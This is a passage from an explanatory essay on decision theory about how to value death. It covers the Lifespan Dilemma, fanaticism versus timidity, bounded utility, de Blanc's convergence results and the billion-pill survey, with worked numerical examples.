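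Luper agrees that the ten years have a value of zero for Kris in either case, because they contain nothing good or bad for him. But he denies that this gives Kris a level of welfare after his death. The number 5 has no temperature, which is different from having a temperature of zero. Similarly, a shoe never feels pleasure or pain, but nobody thinks its welfare is zero. On Luper's view, only something that can have good or bad things happen to it has a level of welfare, and a dead person has lost that ability.

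Feit (2015), in *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*, also argues that the dead have a welfare level of zero. As Carlson and Johansson (2017) explain his argument in *Well-Being without Being?*, Michael Jackson is now neither pleased nor in pain, and this is enough to put his welfare at zero. They reply that most scales don't work this way. Jackson now has neither wealth nor debts, but it would be odd to say that his wealth is zero, which would make him poorer than most Americans and richer than some.

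Luper and his allies seem to have the stronger argument. Whether this matters for a decision depends on the rule the agent follows.

If an agent adds up the value of its future year by year, it makes no difference whether being dead means having zero welfare or no welfare level. Years of either kind add nothing to the total, so both sides of the dispute can assign death a value of 0.

The dispute does matter if the agent cares about its average welfare. In *Whole-Life Welfarism*, Bramble (2014) imagines a man called Rip who is unconscious for a very long time between a wonderful childhood and a wonderful adulthood. Suppose he has 20 years at a welfare level of 10, then 60 unconscious years, then another 20 years at 10. If his welfare is zero while he is unconscious, his average is 4. If he has no welfare level during that time, his average is 10, which fits Bramble's judgement that Rip did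 very well. If every year after death also counted as zero, everyone's average would eventually approach zero, however well they had lived.

A rule against making anyone worse off at any time has the opposite problem. If the dead have zero welfare, killing the lottery winner painlessly makes her worse off for 40 years, so the rule forbids it. If the dead have no welfare level at all, she is never worse off, and the rule allows the killing.

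Bramble's solution is to judge every harm by its effect on a person's life as a whole. On this view, illness and death are both bad because they make a whole life worse, so they belong on the same scale. If illness were instead bad because it made people worse off at certain times, and death were bad for some unrelated reason, there might be no way to weigh an illness against a death.

Death can have a utility even if a dead agent has no level of welfare. An agent that didn't assign death a utility couldn't work out the expected utility of crossing a road unless it left death out of the average, and we have seen that this makes even a 99% chance of death look harmless.

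### Zero from now on and zero in total

Death does not remove the good a life already contained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman called Hilda who dies painlessly at 25. Suppose that each year she lived was worth 4. In one version of the story, if she had lived, she would have had 25 good years worth 6 each and then 5 bad years worth −8 each. In another version, she would have had 25 bad years worth −6 each and then 5 good years worth 4 each.

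| Hilda's life | From age 25 on | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Dies at 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Lives on, mostly well | 110 | 210 |
| Lives on, mostly badly | −130 | −30 |

Dying at 25 lowers her utility by 110 in the first version and raises it by 130 in the other. These differences are the same in both columns because the second column adds 100 to every outcome in the first, including death.

An outcome's value can be counted from now on or over a whole life, but mixing the two can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose Hilda could have an operation that would raise the value of her remaining years from 110 to 160 but has a 30% chance of killing her. Counting from now on, the operation is worth 0.7 × 160 = 112, slightly more than 110. If we add the 100 from her life so far to every outcome, it is worth 0.7 × 260 + 0.3 × 100 = 212, slightly more than 210. But if we use whole-life totals for the outcomes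 in which she lives and 0 for the outcome in which she dies, the operation is worth only 182 and she turns it down.

This error treats death as if it erased the past, so the error grows with age. Consider an 80-year-old whose life so far has been worth 400 and whose remaining years will be worth 20. A treatment would double the 20 but has a 10% chance of killing him. He should accept, since 0.9 × 40 = 36, which is more than 20. On the mixed scale, he would refuse, since 0.9 × 440 = 396, which is less than 420.

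The idea that we lose everything when we die may come from the same confusion. Broome illustrates it with Admiral Nelson, who lost his right arm in the attack on Tenerife and died at Trafalgar with his left arm still attached. After Trafalgar he had no left arm, but only because there was no Nelson, and it would be strange to say that he lost an arm there. Dying deprives people of the rest of their lives, not of everything they had. This is why, as Bradley (2020) points out in *How Bad Is Death?*, the deprivation account doesn't require any connection between how bad a death is and how good the life before it was.

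We can leave out the past only if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Broome describes several alternatives, including the theory that the value of a life is the average of the values of its years. Hilda's average is 4 if she dies at 25, but about 3.8 if she lives on in the first version, because her last five years are so bad. On the average theory, dying at 25 is slightly better for her, although she misses 25 years that are better than any she has had.

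Adding up years also requires a fixed zero, as we saw with experiential utility, so it matters which years we count as neutral. Nagel thinks that if we set aside everything pleasant and unpleasant in a person's experience, what remains is "emphatically positive". Suppose simply being conscious is worth 3 a year. Then a year whose pleasures and pains sum to −2 is still worth living, although a strict hedonist would rather be dead for that year. A year in a coma and a year of being dead both remain at 0. On Nagel's view, then, the utility of death is unchanged, but more kinds of life are better than death.

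The agent can do all this without working out how bad its death would be. In Broome's example, a patient with a terminal disease must decide whether to accept aggressive treatment. She only has to judge how good each possible life would be as a whole, counting death only as the point where that life ends, and then compare the expected utilities of the two options.

### Deaths with different consequences

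Value utility also counts what happens after the agent's death. "She dies tonight" is true of an enormous number of possible histories, and she would much prefer some of them to others, so they probably don't all have the same utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who wants his child to be happy. If she moves so far away that he can never interact with her again, and she is happy there, he has what he wanted, even though he can't experience her happiness. It is hard to see why his death should change that.

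Suppose a mother's value utilities are as follows.

| | Her child lives | Her child dies |
|---|---|---|
| The mother lives | 100 | 20 |
| The mother dies | 60 | 0 |

Their house is on fire and the child is inside. If the mother stays outside, the child will die and she will live, an outcome with a utility of 20. If she goes in, she will certainly save the child but has a 40% chance of dying herself. Going in has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84. She would go in even if she were certain to die, since 60 is more than 20.

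A model that gives every death a utility of 0 gets this wrong. Under that model, she still goes in at a 40% risk, because the expected utility is 0.6 × 100 = 60, compared with 20 for staying outside. But she stays outside if the risk is above 80%, so the model can't represent a mother who would die for her child. Her concern for the child might be entirely reasonable, and if she has it, the model leaves out something she cares about.

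We can still talk about "the utility of death" if we mean an average over what might happen afterwards. Suppose the mother will die of an illness, and the only question is whether her child, who has the same illness, will survive. If the child has a 90% chance of surviving, the mother's death has an expected utility of 54. If the chance is 20%, the expected utility is 12. This number changes with the child's chances, which the mother can sometimes change herself, for instance by paying for treatment.

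So the two deaths we started with may well have different value utilities. The lottery winner might be halfway through a novel that nobody else can finish. The prisoner might know a secret that would endanger his friends if he revealed it under torture. The difference comes only from what happens to the novel and the friends. How pleasant the next few years would have been still counts toward the utility of living on.

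Unfinished projects can't fully explain why death is bad either. Bramble describes a woman called Luna who would have developed a deep interest in poetry if she hadn't died. She had no desire to read poetry while she was alive, so her death didn't frustrate any such desire, but it seems to have deprived her of something valuable.

### An offer to heal the world

The offer to save everyone else in the universe from death and unbearable suffering, mentioned alongside the card game, was originally a gamble. You would die whether you won or lost, with a 0.001 chance of saving everyone else and a 0.999 chance of changing nothing.

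The last condition is important. An agent that gives its own death a single utility, below that of its present life, has to refuse, however good the odds are, because both possible results are the same to it. For an agent that cares about what happens afterwards, they are completely different. Let its present life have a utility of 1, let dying with the world unchanged have a utility of 0, and let dying with the world healed have a utility of H. It should accept if

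0.001 × H > 1,

which means that H must be more than 1,000. With billions of people alive now and perhaps many more to come, someone who cares about strangers even a little might put H far above that. The person who proposed the gamble said he would accept immediately.

Another participant refused. The proposer was astonished and asked him whether events after his own death should have zero utility. He said no, and added that he would accept a 60% chance of death to heal the rest of reality. If this means a 40% chance of success, with death in either case, then H is more than 2.5 for him but less than 1,000. In that case, he prefers some futures without him to his present life, but not by enough to accept the original odds.

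His main reason was that giving every stranger the same weight as oneself leads to absurd results. There could be so many people in the future that it would be wrong to watch a film for fun unless it made you better at saving the world. He preferred to give less weight to each additional person, which, as we saw with the card game, limits how much any number of strangers can matter. The four axioms allow both this and the proposer's much higher value for H. They only require each man to be consistent about the gambles he accepts.

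A third participant said he would accept because he couldn't imagine living a meaningful life after turning down such an offer. This lowers the value of refusing. If refusing would reduce the utility of his remaining life from 1 to 0.1, he should accept whenever H is more than 100.

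## A chain of offers of longer life at slightly more risk

The card player takes a 10% risk of death with every draw. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) describes a series of offers of longer life that each add less than a one-in-a-million risk of death, but someone who keeps accepting them also faces almost certain death.

Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of dying within the hour and an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A stranger who can do anything he promises offers her a trade. She would give him a penny and let him multiply her chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it from 80% to 79.99992%. In return, if she survives, her new lifespan in years will be ten raised to the power of her old one, or 10^(10^(10^10)).

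She should accept if her utility is proportional to the number of years she lives. Yudkowsky points out that she should accept even if her utility is only the logarithm of that number, since the logarithm rises from ten billion to 10^(10^10).

The stranger then repeats the offer for free, and she accepts for the same reason. After about 2.3 billion trades, her promised lifespan is a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, each the exponent of the one below, and her chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. She is unhappy with this, so when the stranger offers to return her original gamble for another penny, she pays and ends up where she began, minus two cents.

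She preferred each gamble in the series to the one before, since she accepted every trade, but she also preferred the first gamble to the last, since she paid to go back. These preferences are not transitive, and the stranger could lead her through the same trades again and charge her another two cents.

She could avoid the circle by refusing one of the trades, but it is hard to defend refusing any particular one. An early commenter on the essay suggested picking one arbitrarily. The stranger next gives her, for free, an 80% chance of a lifespan equal to a tower of ten tens. He then offers to replace it with a tower of tens whose height is that number, if she lets him multiply her chance of survival by 0.9999999999. The gain is far larger than any she accepted before, and the added risk is about ten thousand times smaller. If she refuses now, it is hard to see why she accepted any of the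 earlier offers. Yudkowsky wrote that the dilemma confused him.

Wei Dai made the underlying argument. Like Aumann, he objected that if utility is unbounded, a long enough life is worth any risk short of certain death. Yudkowsky added the chain of trades, so that anyone who rejects this conclusion must also refuse an offer in the chain that looks good on its own.

Making utility grow more slowly doesn't help for long. Suppose her utility is the number of tens in the tower, which starts at 3 and rises by 1 with each of the original trades. She stops after about a million trades, with a 29% chance of survival. But the stranger's later offer raises the number of tens from 10 to something unimaginably large, so she would accept it.

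### Ten times the life at 0.999 of the chance

The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a simpler version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing, in which case she dies tonight. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999, so it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

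| Trades | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 | 9.9 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0067 | 6.7 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. Kosonen (2025) points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that she could have stopped earlier, with a better than 99% chance of ten billion years of life.

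### Reckless, timid or not transitive

We routinely accept small risks and refuse large ones. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paradox, Francis says it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow. Beckstead and Thomas define "timid" and "reckless" exactly.

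A theory is reckless if it implies that, for any finite payoff x, however good, and any probability p above zero, however small, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain. Many philosophers call this view, or one very close to it, fanaticism.

A theory is timid if it sometimes holds that no finite payoff could make up for a slight drop in probability. More precisely, however close we require two probabilities to be, there are a finite payoff x and two probabilities that close together, p > q > 0, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q, for every finite payoff y.

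A theory is non-transitive if it ranks some gamble A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

Every theory must have at least one of these properties. We start with a guaranteed payoff x. If the theory isn't timid, then by some standard of closeness we can always reduce the probability slightly and increase the payoff enough to make the new gamble better. A finite number of these steps takes the probability from 1 down to any p we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

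*Lifespan Dilemma*, the entry on the puzzle by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, suggests that escaping it requires either a bounded utility function or giving up expected utility maximisation. But the proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so giving that up isn't enough on its own. For an agent who does maximise it, transitivity is one of the axioms, so she must be either reckless, if her utility has no upper bound, or timid, if it has one.

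### Changing the value of death

Both stories treat dying tonight as worth zero. Making death worse by a finite amount fails here for the same reason as in the card game. Suppose the dying woman gives death a utility of −1 million, and each extra year of life adds 1. She refuses to trade 1 year for 10, 10 for 100, or 100 for 1,000. But the first four trades together have an expected utility of about 5,966, compared with 1 for the year she has, so she accepts them as a package and then keeps trading. If death has a utility of −D, she prefers a one-in-10²¹ chance of life to a certain year whenever that life is longer than about 10²¹ × (1 + D) years.

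If death has a utility of minus infinity, the dying woman refuses all the devil's offers, just as the card player would refuse to draw. But the woman in Yudkowsky's story already has a 20% chance of dying within the hour, so all her options have an expected utility of minus infinity. Under her theory, she has no reason to prefer an 80% chance of survival to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

### What an upper bound costs

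Suppose instead that T more years of life have a utility of T/(T + 100), which is always below 1, and that death again has a utility of 0. The dying woman accepts five trades, which take her from 1 year to 100,000 years with a total risk of death of about 0.5%. Living 100,000 more years has a utility of just over 0.999. She would refuse a sixth trade, even for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, because it would multiply her chance of survival by 0.999 and could not raise her utility enough to make up for that.

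The utility she gives death changes only the point at which she becomes timid. If she sets it at −9, she stops after four trades, with a ticket for 10,000 years.

Many people may not find her decision to stop very strange. Beckstead and Thomas credit Bernard Williams with the classic defence of the view that extra years of happy life have only limited value, although they doubt that view themselves. On the economics site Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan imagined a gamble in which he would live forever at his current age with probability p and otherwise die instantly and painlessly. He couldn't easily say that he would accept a chance below one third. If he would refuse any smaller chance, his present life is at least a third of the way from death to immortality on his own scale. His main reason was the effect of his death on people he cares about, but he wrote that he'd be unenthusiastic about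 a 50% chance even if he were fully selfish. Some of his readers would have accepted a chance of 5% or 10%, and others wanted at least 50%.

Timidity looks worse when the extra harm risked is trivial. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails adds one second to the hour of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra second matters more than all the extra years, and you should choose the first gamble.

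They also show that anyone who holds a timid theory has to reject at least one step in a series where every step seems to be an improvement. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can adjust it so that, if it works, it usually saves 10,000, but in one case out of a hundred it saves only 999. This seems a clear improvement. Another adjustment raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. On a theory that is timid about this case, the last machine is no better than the original. If the theory is also transitive, it implies that at least one adjustment was not an improvement, even though each adjustment, if the machine works, very probably saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

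An upper bound on value also makes the value of what we do depend on things we can't affect. If the value of the whole world is bounded and distant galaxies are already full of wonderful lives, ending extreme poverty on Earth might make almost no difference. If the bound applies instead to one person's life as a whole, the value of another century depends on how many she has already lived, so she has to take her past into account. That seems less absurd than having to consider distant galaxies.

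Bounded utility can still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the world has gone as well as it seems, its utility is already near the upper bound, so a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the theory is true, a benefit for even a few people adds much more. The utopians may therefore have to reject a policy that would almost certainly help everyone in favor of one that would help a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

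Kosonen (2022) adds in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if an outcome's value is the sum of the value of everyone's lives, maximising a bounded function of that sum can favour a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

Beckstead and Thomas think a lower bound is even harder to accept than an upper one, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Once a possible torture was long enough, an agent with a lower bound would accept any increase in its length to make it very slightly less likely. The devil's ticket involves nothing worse than death, so someone could put an upper bound on the value of long life without accepting that trade.

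### Accepting the long shot

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, the main defender of fanaticism, argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) that avoiding it has severe consequences, including refusing attractive trades and making rankings of options depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

We can illustrate one of Kosonen's arguments with small numbers. Suppose we can either create one happy life for certain or take a 1% chance of creating 101. A distant planet contains an unknown number of happy lives. There is a 1% chance that it contains none, and our gamble would pay off only in that case. There is a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. Adding the lives we create to those on the planet gives these totals.

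| Total happy lives | Chance if we play safe | Chance if we gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

Gambling only turns a 0.01% chance of a total of 1 into a 0.01% chance of a total of 101, so it is clearly better. If what happens on a planet we can't affect is irrelevant to our choice, gambling is also better when we ignore the planet. The same argument works with a one-in-a-trillion chance and a larger prize.

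This is a powerful argument, but its premises conflict in other cases. Kosonen describes a proof that if distant events are always irrelevant, even when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, we must sometimes reject a gamble that is more likely to give a better result. A fanatic can restrict the principle to avoid the conflict, but then needs a reason for the restriction. The argument is also less persuasive for the dying woman, because she cares only about her own years and none of them could be spent on another planet.

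Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. The gamble therefore seems better than any prize it could give her. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless and transitive theory ranks some gambles this way, as long as it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever the first can't turn out worse.

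Such a player will sometimes pay for what she could have had for free. In Kosonen's example, she has a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg gamble. However much she wins, she will afterwards give up her winnings and $100 to play an ordinary St Petersburg gamble, because its expected utility is infinite and her winnings are finite. She foresees this, so she pays $50 in advance to make the swap impossible. She could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing both offers.

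A reckless agent also becomes obsessed with infinite prizes. If she prefers a tiny chance of a long enough life to any guaranteed finite number of years, she must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas note that her main reason not to smoke would then be the chance of living until someone discovers a way to give her infinite value, and the risk of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

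Being unsure whether recklessness is right may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose someone is unsure which of several theories of value is true, and handles this by maximising expected utility across them. Under some plausible assumptions, her own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one of those is unbounded, so is the sum, and she has to act recklessly even if she thinks the reckless theory is probably false. Beckstead and Thomas think we could also take this as a reason not to handle uncertainty about values in this way.

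### When expected utility is undefined

The women in these stories believe everything they're told, but an agent that has to work out for itself what might happen faces a further problem if its utility is unbounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, De Blanc (2007) considers an agent that assigns a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, as some theoretical designs for AI systems do. He proves that if the agent's utility function is also computable, its expected utilities are well defined if and only if the function is bounded.

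We can see why by numbering all possible programs and letting B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function stays above B forever. If one did, we could use it to write a program whose output was larger than that of every program up to and including itself, which is a contradiction. The probabilities of the hypotheses get smaller down the list, but de Blanc assumes that they don't fall below some computable function. Because utility is unbounded, there is always a hypothesis under which it is at least B(n). So under infinitely many hypotheses, the size of the utility, whether positive or negative, is at least 1 divided by the hypothesis's probability. Each of these adds at least 1 to the expected utility or subtracts at least 1 from it, so the sum never converges to a finite number.

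De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An agent like this can't use expected utility to choose between accepting the stranger's offers and refusing them, or even between crossing a road carefully and carelessly.

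The result assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc compares this to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family itself, and he notes that the proof doesn't cover other utility functions. An agent could also consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be to use a bounded utility function.

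*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead keeps utility unbounded and uses hyperreal numbers to measure gambles with infinite expected values. Hyperreal numbers extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes, so a St Petersburg gamble that pays one extra unit can then be worth more than the ordinary one. The theory violates the continuity axiom, but it makes unbounded utility easier to work with. It doesn't help the dying woman, because each of the devil's tickets has a finite expected value and she still has a reason to take the next one.

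### Discounting small chances

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it recently. The simplest version treats any outcome with a probability below some threshold as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas point out that which outcomes we ignore then depends on how finely we describe them. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we list these separately, we ignore the whole 50% chance.

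They suggest a better version, which ignores only the best and worst possible results of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability at each end, and uses them just to break ties. Suppose the threshold is one in ten thousand. The dying woman then accepts 9,205 trades, which leave her chance of survival just above the threshold. She has given up a guaranteed year of life for a 0.01% chance of 10⁹²⁰⁵ years. She refuses the next trade, however large the prize. So she is almost as reckless as before until she reaches the threshold, and extremely timid from then on.

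The rule also has an odd effect on ordinary risks of death, because death is usually among the worst possible results. With this threshold, a healthy person would accept a one-in-20,000 chance of death for a penny. A lower threshold would make her more careful, but it would also lead the dying woman to accept more of the devil's offers.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. If death has utility 0, a chance p of a life with utility u is worth r(p) × u, where r is a function representing her attitude to risk. For a cautious agent, r(p) might be p². Each of the devil's trades then multiplies the value of her ticket by 0.999² × 10, or about 9.98, compared with 9.99 under ordinary expected utility theory, so she still accepts them all. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same problem arises for any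 r that is positive whenever p is positive, unless utility has an upper bound.

### Living with a circle

The remaining option is to give up transitivity, as the woman who paid two cents did. Beckstead and Thomas leave the detailed case for this to the philosopher Larry Temkin. They aren't inclined to reject transitivity themselves, but they think the problems with recklessness and timidity could reasonably make someone more confident in rejecting it.

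Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give our dislike of these long shots. Defenders of fanaticism warn that people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts that people have these biases but still argues for a moderate theory that rejects fanaticism.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends an intermediate position, that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most thorough versions of both fanaticism and its opposite. The most thorough opponent of fanaticism always prefers some certain benefit to a small enough increase in the chance of a better outcome, however much better it is. Suppose she always prefers an extra year for certain to an extra one-in-1,000 chance of any longer life. A machine will pick a number from 1 to 1,000 at random, and she currently stands to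 live 2,000 years whichever it picks. Someone offers to add a year to her life whichever number is picked, but take away 1,000 years if it is number 1. She accepts, then accepts the same offer for number 2, number 3 and so on. After 1,000 trades, she has gained and lost 1,000 years under every number, so she is back where she started, although she thought every trade was an improvement.

An agent with bounded utility avoids this circle because she will refuse at least one of the trades. Tarsney's view allows her to refuse the devil's later offers. But he argues that in real circumstances any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by their expected value, and will therefore sometimes give great weight to small probabilities.

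## Money for a small chance of death

Suppose the devil had offered the dying woman money instead of years of life. Some people feel that no amount of money could make up for even the smallest risk of death. If they are right, death isn't on the same scale as money.

The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed that expected utility theory rules this view out. Suppose you could get one cent, nothing, or one cent with a tiny chance of death. You presumably prefer the safe cent to nothing. Arrow's version of the continuity axiom, which he called monotone continuity, then requires you to prefer the risky cent to nothing as well, as long as the chance of death is small enough. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) quotes his admission that this may sound "outrageous at first blush". Arrow also suggested replacing the cent with a billion dollars. The gamble then looks much better, and a defender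 of the axiom can say that a cent justifies a much smaller risk.

### Death at minus infinity

The simplest way to put death beyond any price is to give it a utility of minus infinity. When Caplan (2018) offered his readers immortality or instant death on the flip of a coin, one answered that the value of death is minus infinity, not zero. Another replied that if that were true, everyone would wear a seat belt and use their turn signals.

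A driver who assigns death a utility of minus infinity has no reason to prefer wearing a seat belt to leaving it off. Every option carries some risk of death, so every option has an expected utility of minus infinity. The woman in Yudkowsky's story is in the same position.

She could instead rank avoiding death above everything else. She would then always choose the option with the lowest chance of death and consider other things only to break ties. She would wear the seat belt, but two options almost never carry exactly the same chance of death, so the other things she cares about would almost never affect her choice. She would give up her friends and her work to lower the risk by one part in a trillion.

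Ignoring very small differences in risk doesn't solve this. If she treats any difference below one in ten million as a tie, she'll accept a cent for an extra one-in-twenty-million risk of death, and then another cent for another risk of that size. After ten million of these trades, she has gained $100,000 and taken on about a 39% chance of death.

There is one familiar case in which a utility of minus infinity gives sensible advice. Consider a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so she treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Suppose she can bet at even odds on something that has a 90% chance of happening. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, her expected utility changes by

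0.9 × ln(1 + f) + 0.1 × ln(1 − f),

which is greatest when f is 0.8. She bets most of her money, but she would never bet all of it, even if her chance of winning were 99.9999%.

The card player faced the same odds, but she had to stake her whole life on every draw. The gambler can keep some money back, so she always has an option with no chance of ruin. If her bank had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing and taking everything she had, whatever she did, all her bets would have an expected utility of minus infinity and, like the driver, she could not use expected utility to choose between her options.

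### Rejecting continuity only for small gains

A more moderate view is that some gains are too small to justify any risk of death, although larger ones might. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, state the first part of this view in terms of three outcomes. If the best outcome is only slightly better than the second best, no chance of getting the best is worth any risk of the worst. Someone who thinks this can still accept continuity when the three outcomes are close together, so she might risk a bruise for $10 but not death.

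Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* shows that this position is hard to maintain. Suppose we rank outcomes for her, from gaining $10 down through a bruise, a broken finger and a broken leg to death, with as many steps between as we like. She accepts some small risk of a bruise for the $10. It also seems that for any risk of a bruise, there is a smaller risk of a broken finger that she would find exactly as bad. The same is true of a broken finger and a broken leg, and so on down the list. If indifference is transitive, there must be some risk of death that she would accept for $10. The argument doesn't use the independence axiom, so she can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting that axiom.

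She can avoid the conclusion by denying one of the steps. Stefánsson describes a consistent set of conditions under which outcomes below some threshold count as catastrophic, and no risk of an outcome just below the threshold is equivalent to a risk of an outcome just above it. A risk of catastrophe can still be worth taking if the gain is large enough.

Death is an awkward place for a threshold like this, though. Dying now is only slightly worse than dying in a minute, which is only slightly worse than dying in two minutes, and so on up to dying in forty years. Somewhere in this series, she would have to accept a small risk of dying at one time but refuse every risk, however tiny, of dying a minute earlier. The threshold could be vague, but it is hard to see why there should be one.

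### One pill in a billion

Many people refuse tiny risks of death for large sums, whatever the theory implies. In February 1998, the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an e-mail asking whether they would play a hypothetical game. They would choose and swallow one of a billion identical pills. One contained a poison that was certain to kill them, and the rest were harmless. If they survived, they would get a million francs (€152,450), tax-free.

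*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports that 33 of the 64 people who replied said no. If we multiply the prize by a billion, each of them seems to have valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's total income at the time. Estimates of the value of a life based on jobs and other real choices usually fall between $1.7 million and $7 million. The people who refused were familiar with probability, since 84% of the group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Age, sex, income, position and having children did not predict people's answers.

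Chanel and Chichilnisky asked again in January 2009. They reached 57 of the original 64 people and added 63 newer members of the centre. This time, 77 of the 120 refused.

| | Refused | Accepted | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 33 | 31 | 52% |
| 2009 | 77 | 43 | 64% |

Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 had changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had a child in the meantime. One said they now had two children and didn't want to add even a tiny risk that might hurt them. Another was married with twins, "fully happy", and wanted nothing more. A third switched from no to yes after realising that they took much bigger risks every day for much smaller rewards.

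### Giving rare disasters their own weight

Chichilnisky thinks that people who refuse the pill may be rational and that the problem is monotone continuity. She calls a ranking of gambles insensitive to rare events if, for any two gambles, there is some probability so small that changing both gambles' outcomes in any way on an event less likely than that would not reverse their order. She proves that a ranking satisfies monotone continuity if and only if it is insensitive in this sense.

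Her alternative has three axioms. The ranking must be linear and continuous, where two gambles count as close only if their utilities are close in almost every possible state of the world. It must be sensitive to rare events. It must also be sensitive to frequent events, so that fear of disaster doesn't drive out everything else. She shows that any ranking that satisfies all three has the form

λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term that depends only on rare events),

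where λ is between 0 and 1. The second term is not an expected value under any ordinary probability distribution, because it gives weight to events even as their probability shrinks to nothing. When there are only finitely many options, Chanel and Chichilnisky describe the rule as similar to a mixture of expected utility and the utility of the worst possible outcome.

Suppose λ is 0.99, death has a utility of 0, a person's present life has a utility of 1, and the prize would raise this to 1 + g. Refusing the pill is worth 1. If the chance of death is p, swallowing it is worth

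0.99 × (1 − p) × (1 + g) + 0.01 × 0.

Even when p is almost zero, this is greater than 1 only if g is more than about 0.0101. So she refuses a cent no matter how many pills are in the pile, but she may accept a billion dollars if it would improve her life by more than about 1% of the difference between her life and death. Chichilnisky wants to allow this pattern, and adds in *The foundations of statistics with black swans* (2009) that someone with an incurable cancer might swallow a pill that a healthy person would refuse.

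The problem with this simple version is its assumption that she can't die if she refuses. If she might also have a fatal stroke this afternoon, death is the worst possible outcome of both options, so the second term is the same for each. Under the rule, she should then compare only their expected utilities. The rule therefore explains her refusal only if she believes she is otherwise completely safe.

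The experiment is also weaker evidence against monotone continuity than it seems. *The foundations of statistics with black swans* describes people who refuse to choose a pill no matter how large the pile is, but the e-mail asked about only one pile. Monotone continuity requires only that people would accept some risk, which might be one in a trillion, so they can refuse a one-in-a-billion risk without violating it. Some of the people who refused said that the prize was too small, or that they would have played if they had been very poor, so they hadn't ruled out every trade.

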